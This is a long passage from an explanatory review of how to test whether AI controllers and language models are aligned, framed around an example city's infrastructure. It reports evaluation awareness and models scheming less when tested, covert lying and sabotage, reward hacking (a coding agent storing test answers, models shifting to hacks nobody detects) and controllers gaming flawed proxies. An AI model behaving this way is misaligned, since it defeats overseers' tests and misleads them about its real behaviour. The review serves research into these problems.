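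The tester could close this particular gap by asking whether the system would give up 1 unit of commuter time for a unit of quiet, and whether it would give up 3. The city would accept the first trade and refuse the second. But someone has to think of noise before the tester can write those questions. Engineers face the same difficulty when they choose a controller's reward.

### Experiments on grids and roads

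The two questions above ask for preferences between courses of events. Brown and colleagues prove that testers can also verify exact alignment with three other kinds of query:

| What the tester can obtain | Queries needed, with k features |
|---|---|
| The system's weights | 1 |
| Its reward for chosen situations | At most k |
| Its estimates of long-run value | At most k(d + 1), where d is the most situations that can follow one action |
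| Its preferences between courses of events | Few, because random questions shrink the region of uncertainty exponentially |

The second and third methods recover the weights by solving equations. With three features and four possible consequences of each action, the third method needs at most 15 queries.

One experiment used a small grid representing an island. Reaching the goal added 50 points, each step on land subtracted 1, and each step in water subtracted 50. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational system that used the same features. One checked that the system preferred reaching the goal to wandering on land, and the other that it preferred crossing land to crossing water.

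Brown and colleagues then generated random grids and tested 50 misaligned agents. Asking an agent for its weights or preferences gave perfect accuracy. They also tried three methods based only on the actions an agent chose. One of these covered every high-stakes situation and needed more questions as the grids grew, although the values under test were no more complicated. The other two needed fewer questions but sometimes passed a misaligned agent.

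A second set of experiments used a driving simulator and a tester with no written reward function. An algorithm presented pairs of trajectories for a simulated person to compare, then built a test from the comparisons. The best tests classified every system correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons the person had made. Collecting more than 50 comparisons barely improved the tests.

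With real human preferences, the best accuracy fell from 100% to 72% in a pilot study that used the researchers themselves as subjects. They had aimed for an even mix of aligned and misaligned systems, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They had no hidden formula to check the results against, so they counted a system as aligned if its driving looked reasonable. They describe that procedure as unjustified, because it misses situations a sensible driver would rarely get into. The drop in accuracy therefore can't be attributed entirely to the test, but it does suggest that the problem is much harder when the true objective exists only in people's heads.

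### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the system to be rational, meaning that it always picks an action that maximises its own reward. The tester can then infer how the system will act from what it prefers. Without that assumption, a correct answer shows only that the system knows what the city wants, not that it will act on it. Randomness in a language model's output weakens the evidence further, since the same question may get different answers. A controller trained by reinforcement learning comes closer to being rational in this sense, though training may leave it well short of the best policy.

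Brown and colleagues regard shared features as their biggest assumption. The city and the system must describe situations in the same terms, such as minutes of delay or units of noise. They point out that a feature can be as complicated as the output of a neural network, and that other researchers have built robots that detect when their features can't explain a person's behaviour and ask for help. A test may still be useful if its features only approximate what people care about, but approximation is risky for a city. The average outage per district may track the longest outage for a household on a ventilator for years, then fail to track it in the week when outages are worst.

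The tester also has to know the true objective, either as a formula or well enough to compare options reliably. In the driving experiments, one person's preferences defined the right answer, but for a city it has to come from a political decision about how to weigh residents' preferences. A perfect test would then verify that the system agrees with the council's weights, so if the council had undervalued Harbour, an aligned system would undervalue it too.

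Finally, Brown and colleagues show that no finite number of observed actions can prove exact alignment if the tester knows nothing else about the system's policy, because a system that acts at random might choose correctly every time. A controller that makes the right choice at a junction 99% of the time, and a dangerous one otherwise, has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a mistake. The tester would need 299 trials of the same situation to bring that chance below 5%.

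If the tester can read the probability of each action, a complete check is possible in principle, but the number of situations makes it impractical. A junction with four approaches and up to 20 waiting vehicles on each has 21⁴, or 194,481, combinations of queues. Ten such junctions together have nearly 8 × 10⁵².

### Two purpose-built environments

Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment that has the same situations and the same reward for each, provided the tester can build any environment. The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of known features.

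The method uses gambles to measure how the system rates each situation. Suppose the city rates situations from 0, a blackout everywhere, to 1, every service running. It rates "one district without power" at 0.8, and the tester wants to check that the system's rating is within 0.05 of that. In the first environment, the system can leave one district dark permanently or gamble on a 75% chance of full service and a 25% chance of a total blackout, also permanent. It should leave the district dark. In the second environment, the chance of full service is 85%, and it should gamble. A rational system that makes both choices must rate the situation between 0.75 and 0.85. The tester builds a similar pair of choices for every other situation between the best and the worst. If the system chooses correctly throughout, the total rating its policy achieves can fall short of the best achievable total by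 at most a tenth of the largest total the scale allows.

Although the test uses only two environments, the tester has to obtain the system's choice in every situation in each one, so the work still grows with the number of situations. The council would need to list every state the city could be in and rate each one before testing began. No city could offer its controller a real 25% chance of a permanent blackout, so the environments would have to be simulations. The result would then depend on the system treating simulated stakes as it would real ones.

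### What no program can decide

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain why no program can determine from its code whether a system is aligned, for every AI system. They assume that people have already stated what they want by writing a judge function, which examines an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The program would then have to determine whether a given system satisfies the judge on every input.

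That question falls under Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. The theorem states that if a yes-or-no question about what a program computes has different answers for different programs, no algorithm can answer it correctly for all of them. The intuition is that if a universal checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The checker would be wrong about that program, so it could not be universal.

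The theorem shows that no single method works for every program. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is aligned with a particular judge, and Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should design systems so that such proofs are possible. They could start with components proven to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

An ordinary neural network without open-ended loops can in principle be checked on every possible input, because it always finishes after a fixed number of steps. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values. A junction controller with eight sensors that each report 4 bits has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which would take roughly 72 minutes to check at a million per second. With 100 bits of input, checking at the same rate would take around 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Checking whole regions of similar inputs together can save some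 of that work.

Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach: run the judge on every output as the system operates, and issue an approved default whenever the judge rejects one. In the example city, a filter could compare each proposed water pressure setting with a required minimum and fall back on the ordinary schedule if the setting was too low. The guarantee holds however badly the network behaves, because the network can't issue a command that the filter has rejected.

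But the guarantee covers only what can be written into the judge. "The cuts are fair" is harder to write as code than "No district loses power for more than two hours a day." The filter also needs an acceptable default for every situation. In a severe shortage, every possible rota might break the two-hour rule, leaving the filter with nothing safe to substitute. It is also harder to prove how a command will affect infrastructure and residents than to prove that it satisfies a rule.

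Language model agents bring back the original difficulty because they may never stop. A single call to a language model always stops, if only because the software limits its length, but an agent calls the model repeatedly until it decides that the task is done. A judge that examines one output at a time may also miss the combined effect of many, such as twenty small reductions in water pressure that could each look harmless. Melo and colleagues would force the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps, for example with a counter. A water service has to run continuously, so a city would more sensibly limit each planning cycle and have the judge check the history of commands as well as the latest one. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, but does not make the system aligned.

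Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that halting secures a guarantee only for one fixed system. He argues that when systems rewrite themselves, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a certified property will survive the next change. He concludes that certification can last only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving. Like Rice's theorem, his argument concerns a method that would work for every system, so engineers may still be able to verify a specific update. For a city, this means that a certificate applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If a supplier retrains the language model in March, test results from January don't automatically apply to the retrained model.

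### Systems that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a system behaves the same when tested as in service. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can undermine that assumption. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows formally that if a system's behaviour can depend on any signal that accompanies testing, good results establish only that it behaves well when tested. Some systems that pass may behave badly elsewhere, and more testing of the same kind cannot identify them.

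After Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, it complied perfectly when prompts openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when they did not. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often it does so by accident.

The dependence doesn't have to be strategic. A junction controller trained on clean simulator data may perform well in the simulator and badly on a street with faulty sensors, without representing anything about tests. Santos-Grueiro notes that strategic and non-strategic causes can look identical from inside the evaluation. Testing remains useful in both cases because a failure, such as cutting off a hospital in a trial, shows that the system can fail in that way.

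The best-known evidence from leading language models comes from a September 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. The forum version of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes 26 evaluations that looked for covert actions, such as lying and sabotage. The two organizations then trained models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reported that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for its o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

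Some of that roughly thirtyfold improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) acknowledges that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the results. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers established that this recognition caused the models to scheme less. The 0.4% figure is therefore better evidence of how o3 behaves in tests than of how it would behave in a control room.

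More recent models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could distinguish 413 records of AI activity in evaluations from 333 in real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

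These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on the method. Questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, and every model used as a judge rated records of Claude models at work as more like real use. The real-use records came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's private traffic, let alone a water utility's logs.

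A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance, and another in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The effect probably varies between models and tasks, which would help explain why these findings differ from the o3 result. A council therefore can't apply a standard correction to a test score and would have to measure the effect for the model it intends to use.

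The city could also make its trials look more like ordinary work. Li and colleagues discuss a method that takes a real conversation, removes the AI's last response and has the model under test write a new one. A control room could similarly stop the record of an evening just before a decision and ask the new system to make it. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, traces of the model that produced the original conversation remained even after they had replaced nine messages. The city's logs would likewise contain the previous controller's decisions.

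### Looking for hidden objectives

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and auditors can read it. If the example system wrote that it was cutting Harbour's power because few people there complain, the council would learn a reason for the cuts that a month of outage figures might not reveal. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that its anti-scheming results depend on being able to read and trust what the models write.

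Li and colleagues describe written signs that a model recognizes a test as a lower bound on how often it actually does. They report that such signs rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that don't reason in writing mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, though nothing clearly indicated that they were unaware of it. The narrow controllers in the example city write nothing. Engineers can read the reward in the code to see what the controllers were trained towards, but the trained network may have learned something slightly different.

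Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. Li and colleagues review several such studies. One used simple statistical detectors to find a signal inside Llama-3.3-70B that the model recognised a test, and another found similar signals across four families of models whose internals are public. In further experiments, strengthening or suppressing such signals changed the models' safety-related behaviour. Auditors can therefore suppress a model's recognition of the test and check whether it behaves worse. If it does, its original score overstated how safely it behaves.

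The studies of these methods in Li and colleagues' September 2026 review each detect or alter one property at a time. None produces a list of what a model values and how much, which the simplest test by Brown and colleagues requires. Outsiders also can't examine the internals of closed commercial models, so a council that bought one would need the developer either to grant access or to examine the model for it. If the developer did the examination, the council would be relying on the developer's account of its own product.

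A city could test its auditors with a blind audit. One team would train a hidden objective into a copy of the system, such as favouring districts with high property values. A second team, told nothing about the objective, would try to discover it from the system's behaviour, written reasoning and internal workings. Repeating this with different objectives, and with some unaltered copies, would give an estimate of how often the auditors miss a problem and how often they report one that isn't there.

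The strength of the evidence from a clean audit depends on how often the auditors miss hidden objectives. Suppose the council starts with a 20% suspicion that its system has a hidden objective, and its auditors never raise false alarms. If they miss one planted objective in ten, a clean audit lowers the suspicion to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. If they miss half, the suspicion falls only to about 11%. Both figures assume that an objective the system acquired by accident would be as easy to find as one that engineers planted. An accidental objective may well be harder to find, because a planted one is usually something that somebody could describe in a sentence.

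## Experiments with traffic and epidemic controllers given flawed goals

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained controllers of very different sizes in simulators. They trained each controller on one of nine flawed proxies for the true objective, then scored it on both the proxy and the true objective. For five of the proxies, the true score fell as the controllers became more capable. Four of those declines were sudden, all in simulations of road traffic or an epidemic.

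### Four simulators and nine proxies

In the traffic simulator, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The controller sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars and observes only those cars and their nearest neighbours. One road layout has a ramp joining a highway, and another narrows from four lanes to one.

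The epidemic simulator uses data from Austin, Texas. Each day the controller receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and then tightens, relaxes or maintains the five-stage social distancing rules. The other two settings are a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin and the Atari game Riverraid.

Pan and colleagues sort flawed proxies into three kinds. A proxy with the wrong weights includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with the wrong concept measures something different from what people care about, such as average speed instead of journey time. A proxy with the wrong scope covers only some places or times.

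| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true score fall? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Weights | No | No |
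| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

These numbers are too small to show which kind of flaw is most dangerous. The researchers also built the proxies themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real engineers' proxies go wrong.

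The table shows the results when Pan and colleagues made the neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the setting. They also tried other ways of making controllers more capable. When traffic controllers could set acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true score fell. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement raised both scores at first and then lowered the true one, although using larger networks had not lowered it.

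### A car that never joins the highway

The clearest failure came from replacing journey time with average speed. Pan and colleagues don't give speeds for individual cars, but made-up ones show how it works. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and the controller drives an eleventh, which is on the ramp. To let it in, the ten slow to 27 metres per second while it joins at 20. The average speed is

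(10 × 27 + 20) / 11 = 26.4.

If the ramp car stops for good, the ten can drive at 30, and the average becomes

(10 × 30 + 0) / 11 = 27.3.

Stopping scores better than merging on the proxy, although one traveller never arrives. Merging gives a shorter average journey time. Over 2,700 metres, merging produces ten trips of 100 seconds and one of 135, an average of 103 seconds. Stopping saves each of the ten drivers 10 seconds, but if the eleventh driver waits on the ramp for an hour, the average rises to 409 seconds.

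In the experiment, smaller networks learned to merge and slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp. All of them were trained on the same flawed proxy objective. The smaller networks probably behaved well because they failed to find the plan that scored best, so their good behaviour was not evidence that the objective was sound.

The scope flaw also made the true score drop suddenly. Pan and colleagues illustrate this flaw with a city that monitors speeds only on highways, because monitoring every road would cost too much, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. In the example city, a signal controller with sensors only on the main roads could hold 50 cars at red lights in Harbour's side streets, and the queue it recorded would be 50 cars shorter.

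### An epidemic controller that ignored politics

The true objective in the epidemic setting balances economic, health and political costs, but one proxy left out the political cost. Larger networks trained on this proxy tightened social distancing rules earlier than smaller ones did. They did well on health and the economy, keeping both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low.

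But the controllers imposed strict rules while hospitals showed few signs of an outbreak. Pan and colleagues argue that this could provoke public unrest, and their true objective deducts points for it. The result fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, since the controllers used up public patience when their flawed goal had no penalty for losing it.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much political cost should matter. Many epidemiologists might prefer early restrictions, but hardly anyone would defend leaving a car on a ramp indefinitely. The experiment shows that the controller ignored political cost when its designers left it out of the goal, but it can't show that acting early in an epidemic is wrong.

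### Sudden shifts and how well detectors caught them

Pan and colleagues call the four sudden declines phase transitions, by analogy with water abruptly turning to ice. Past a certain network size, the proxy score jumped and the true score dropped, usually because the controller had switched to a different kind of plan. If engineers in the example city tested three small versions of a controller and extended the trend, they could fail to predict what a larger version would do.

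In most cases where the true score fell, the proxy and the true score were still positively correlated. A city could therefore check its proxy against past data, find a close match and still get a harmful controller.

The true score may be unavailable once a controller is in use, so Pan and colleagues tested whether software could spot bad controllers without it. They gave each detector a trusted controller with acceptable results and tested it on 74 others, 38 of which were problematic. The detector measured how differently the trusted controller and the one being tested would act in the same situations. A detector's score shows how well it ranks problematic controllers above acceptable ones, and guessing would score 50%.

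| Flaw | Average difference (Jensen-Shannon) | Average difference (Hellinger) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are two standard measures of how much probability distributions differ. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one flaw, and a city would not know in advance which flaw its controller had. The test was also easier than real monitoring, because one of the researchers labelled the controllers by their true scores and left out the ambiguous ones.

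Pan and colleagues suggested that training could use a good detector to discourage bad behaviour, but warned that the controller would then learn to get around it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports this effect in language models. When the researchers penalised the reward hacks they could detect, the models converged on a high rate of hacks they could not detect.

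### Staying close to a trusted policy

A city could instead limit how far a controller departs from a trusted way of operating. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases both a definition of reward hacking and a remedy on this idea. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a controller trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

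By this definition, average speed looks like a sensible goal because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. But human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so their driving gives almost no information about whether higher speeds would still go with shorter journeys if they did.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. The controller should maximise

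proxy score − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward there. The closer r is to 1, the smaller the penalty. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies spend their time. To compute it, take each combination of situation and action, square its share of the new controller's time, divide by its share under the base policy, add up the results and subtract 1.

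Suppose human-driven cars spend 1% of their time stopped on a ramp and a new controller would make that 9%. Treating everything else as one category,

χ² = 0.09² / 0.01 + 0.91² / 0.99 − 1 = 0.65.

If human-driven cars spent only 0.1% of their time there, the same controller would have a χ² of 7.9. Behaviour that the base policy almost never produces raises χ² sharply, whether or not anyone has thought to forbid it.

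The formula comes from a theorem that puts a floor under the true result:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The proxy and true gains are both relative to the base policy and in standard deviations. With r at 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least about 0.65 when χ² is 0.65. When χ² is 7.9, the lower bound is −0.86, so the controller might have made things worse. The theorem lets engineers rule out reward hacking when the lower bound is above zero, but it doesn't guarantee that they can find a controller that meets this condition.

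Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the same kinds of traffic and epidemic problems as Pan and colleagues. The scores below are true scores, in thousands for traffic, and values closer to zero are better:

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, penalising unfamiliar actions | −1.29 | −12.29 |
| Proxy, penalising unfamiliar situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 |
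| True objective | −0.93 | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented the disasters in the top row. In traffic, it closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true objective. In the epidemic, even the best variant, which scored −10.24, closed only 21%. A controller that has to stay near existing practice can't improve on it much when that practice is far from good. If the example city's engineers have always neglected Harbour, their new controller will probably neglect it too.

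Penalising unfamiliar actions alone worked less well because small changes add up. In the insulin simulator, a controller that gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

A city would find the penalty harder to set than the researchers did. The formula depends on r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalties and reported the one with the best true score for each method. But they found that the χ² penalty on situations worked over a fairly wide range, so a rough guess at r might be enough.

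Another approach is to correct the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a controller on the proxy, then ask whether its behaviour or that of a reference policy is better. A second network uses the answers to learn a correction, which mainly lowers the reward for behaviour the proxy overrated. The researchers then repeat the cycle with the corrected proxy.

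In both the traffic and epidemic tests, the repaired proxy produced controllers that beat the reference policy. After the first round of comparisons, no other method did better, including the penalty for straying from a trusted policy, although in traffic the lead over some methods was not statistically significant. However, the preferences used to repair the proxy came from a program that knew the true reward and added some random error. Real residents would have to watch pairs of simulated weeks and say which they preferred, and they wouldn't all agree.

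### Flawed rewards in recent infrastructure research

Engineers often reward signal controllers for shorter delays, shorter queues, less waiting, higher throughput or higher speed, according to *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026). For a few controllers, the reward also includes pedestrians' waiting time or bus passengers' delay.

The choice of vehicle measure can matter a great deal. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, trained four controllers for one simulated junction, changing only the reward. The controller penalised for total waiting time had the shortest average journey, 22.6 seconds, but only 381 vehicles got through. The best of the others served 664, with an average journey of 41.9 seconds. A city that compared the controllers by journey time would therefore have picked the worst one,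 probably because the average covered only the vehicles that got through. That controller also had by far the longest waits of the four, so it had failed at its own target rather than hacked its reward.

The controller that served 664 vehicles was trained to maximise average speed, the same proxy that stranded the ramp car. But it used a small network and could only choose which of two roads got the green light, so its success is weak evidence that average speed would work as a target for a more capable controller or a different road layout.

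Some engineers look for such loopholes before training. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates seven junctions in Atlanta and, at each one, counts only the delay that vehicles experience there. If delay from earlier junctions carried over, vehicles on the main road would arrive with large totals and the signals would favour them over those on side streets.

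*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) describes the risk that a grid controller could learn to crash the grid early if it loses points at every step and a collapse ends the simulation. For example, a controller that loses one point an hour scores −24 for running the grid for a day, but only −1 for blacking it out after an hour. The researchers therefore made the reward positive in most situations.

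Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to real buildings in *From Data to Valves*, which describes a controller for hotel cooling. They penalise energy use above a target but give no bonus for using less, because a controller could earn that bonus by shutting the valves while guests overheated. A further penalty keeps the controller near the policy already in place, much as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, and fixed code stops any command from moving a valve by more than 10 percentage points at a time. The controller has run only in shadow mode on 104 cooling units, which means the system logs its advice but never carries it out. Ali and colleagues say they have not yet established its effect on comfort or energy use.

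These precautions all address loopholes that somebody foresaw. They can't tell a council how many others remain.

### Whether more capable systems still exploit more

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as AI systems grew. The evidence for language models is mixed and depends on whether "more capable" means better at understanding a task or more heavily trained on a flawed reward.

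In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with two sets of tests. The agents could see the tests of individual features but not the tests of those features in combination. This is like checking the example city's pumps and signals separately, then testing them together during a power cut. All the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but none closed it.

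The gap also widened as programs got larger. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. More attempts at a task did not reliably shrink it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the tests. Other failures may have been honest mistakes, since an agent that tries and fails to make features work together also scores badly on the hidden tests. The gap therefore overstates deliberate gaming, which may account for part of the difference between weak and strong models.

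Other studies also found less hacking by stronger models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used models that handle images and text, larger models hacked less, but the largest still hacked 11.9% of the time with an improved reward. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, with no significant trend over time across the models tested, but it could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this possibility, since hacking rose with difficulty for most of the five models it tested. Telling models to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not end it.

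*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks and linked reinforcement learning to substantially more reward hacking.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran an experiment closer to city government. They reconstructed 32 real sets of regulations as they stood before officials closed known loopholes, then trained a language model to get the best outcome under each. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the researchers added a rule against it and continued. The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that officials later closed. Without this training, the model found 54% when the researchers drew the same number of answers from it, so it already had most of the ability. It may also have read about some of these loopholes, which were public knowledge.

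These results probably differ from Pan and colleagues' because their controllers had no information about the goal except the reward, so a larger network could only get better at maximising it. A language model also has written instructions and everything it learned from human text, so a stronger one can better infer what people meant. In the example city, the signal and pump controllers resemble those of Pan and colleagues, so upgrading them calls for more caution. For the language model agent, the bigger worry would be a supplier that kept training it on outage minutes or complaint counts.

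### What a simulator cannot settle

Each of these infrastructure experiments needed someone to write down the true objective, but no such document exists for a real city. Two studies that simulated insulin treatment chose different objectives. Pan and colleagues took the true objective to be a low cost of treatment, as it might be for a patient with little money, and treated health risk as the flawed proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which raised the overall cost, with insulin priced at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Laidlaw and colleagues used a simulator of the same disease but made health the true objective, with a flawed proxy that put too much weight on saving money. A controller that protected the patient at great expense would fail by the first standard and do well by the second.

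A simulator can also be wrong about the physical world. Some of the Riverraid agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level, where it could survive without shooting. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes this kind of reward hacking, which exploits a loosely built environment and is not fixed by repairing the reward, from the kind that exploits a badly chosen reward.

Ali and colleagues first trained their hotel controller in a simulator built from the building's own records. In those records, valves were open when rooms were hot, because the old controller had opened them to cool the rooms. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation but not the cooling effect. They eventually abandoned the simulator and trained the controller directly on the recorded data. A city that built a traffic simulator from records of its old signal timings could make the same mistake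 and conclude that long green lights cause queues.

A council could still learn a lot by scoring each proposed controller against several competing versions of the true objective. A plan that strands a car on a ramp would score badly under almost all of them. The early epidemic restrictions would score well under some and badly under others, so the council would know it had a political choice to make before switching the controller on.

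## How language models behave when tested on values and put in charge of simulated towns

Unlike the traffic and epidemic controllers, a language model can describe human values on request, so researchers can compare its descriptions with its choices. They have done this using multiple-choice questions, written advice and simulated towns that run for weeks.

### Stated values and chosen actions

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human values into ten kinds, including security, benevolence, power and tradition. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured these values in ten language models and in 55 people born and living in the United States. The models and people first completed a standard questionnaire, rating how well short portraits of a person fit them. They then read dilemmas taken from Reddit posts about matters such as jobs, money and marriage, and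 for each one chose among four actions that each expressed a different value. Most of the models answered all 3,000 dilemmas, and each person answered about 110.

The researchers then compared the ten questionnaire scores with how often respondents chose the actions for each value. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the 47 people who passed enough attention checks. With only ten values to compare, the difference between these figures means little. Both suggest that a questionnaire is a poor guide to choices. If the council in the example city asked a supplier's model to fill one in, it would learn little about which plan the model would recommend in a power shortage.

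Part of the gap between the models' stated values and their chosen actions may come from the actions they were offered. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, wrote those actions, and the ones they wrote for some values may have been worse than others. If seeking power is a bad way to settle most family quarrels, models will avoid the action that represents power, whatever they said about power in the questionnaire. The results also may not carry over to decisions such as switching off a district's electricity, because the models only picked actions from a list.

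The choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher, whether American or Chinese companies had built them. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79, which indicates almost opposite priorities, to 0.98. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the people's average, but a model can match an average closely and still be far from many of the people in it. Because the models are so alike, if the council consulted ten models from ten suppliers about the power cuts, their agreement might be little more informative than one model's answer.

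In another experiment, Huang and colleagues gave four models a value and asked them to choose the action that best reflected it. The models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell when the models were told instead to play a person who strongly held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for the value of achievement. The effect is modest, but it suggests that an official should ask "which rota best protects residents' security?" rather than tell the model to act as someone who cares about security.

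### Whether reasoning first closes the gap

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested the common hope that a model will act more consistently if it thinks a problem through. They used 4,941 scenarios in which somebody asks for advice. For each scenario, a model first marked whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then replied straight away and, in a separate trial, replied after four steps of reasoning. Two OpenAI models together identified which values each text encouraged or discouraged.

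Two of the five metrics compare the model's stated values with its reply:

- **Alignment rate** is a macro-F1 score. For each of the three labels (encourage, neutral, discourage), F1 combines two proportions: how many of the reply's uses of the label match the stated values, and how many of the stated uses reappear in the reply. Averaging over the labels gives rare ones as much weight as common ones. A perfect match scores 1.
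- **Alignment distance** measures how far the reply strays. It scores the labels +1, 0 and −1, adds up the differences across the ten values and divides by 20, the largest possible total.

Suppose a resident asks the example city's agent whether to report a neighbour who is tapping a power line. The agent marks security and conformity as values to encourage and the rest as neutral. Its reply encourages security but discourages conformity. The difference is 0 for security and 2 for conformity, so the distance is 2/20, or 0.1.

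The other three metrics compare the values in the reasoning with those in the reply. If the value "security" appears in the reasoning for 100 scenarios and in 80 of the replies to them, its survival rate is 80% and its suppression rate is 20%. Emergence is the share of replies that contain a value when the reasoning did not.

On the full set, GPT-4o's alignment rate fell from 0.451 when it replied at once to 0.422 when it reasoned first. Its distance rose from 0.169 to 0.179. A distance of 0.169 amounts to about 3.4 points of difference per scenario, as if three or four values that the model had said it would encourage did not appear in the reply. Rakshit and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three other models on about 500 of the scenarios:

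| Model | Alignment rate, immediate reply | Alignment rate, reasoning first | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
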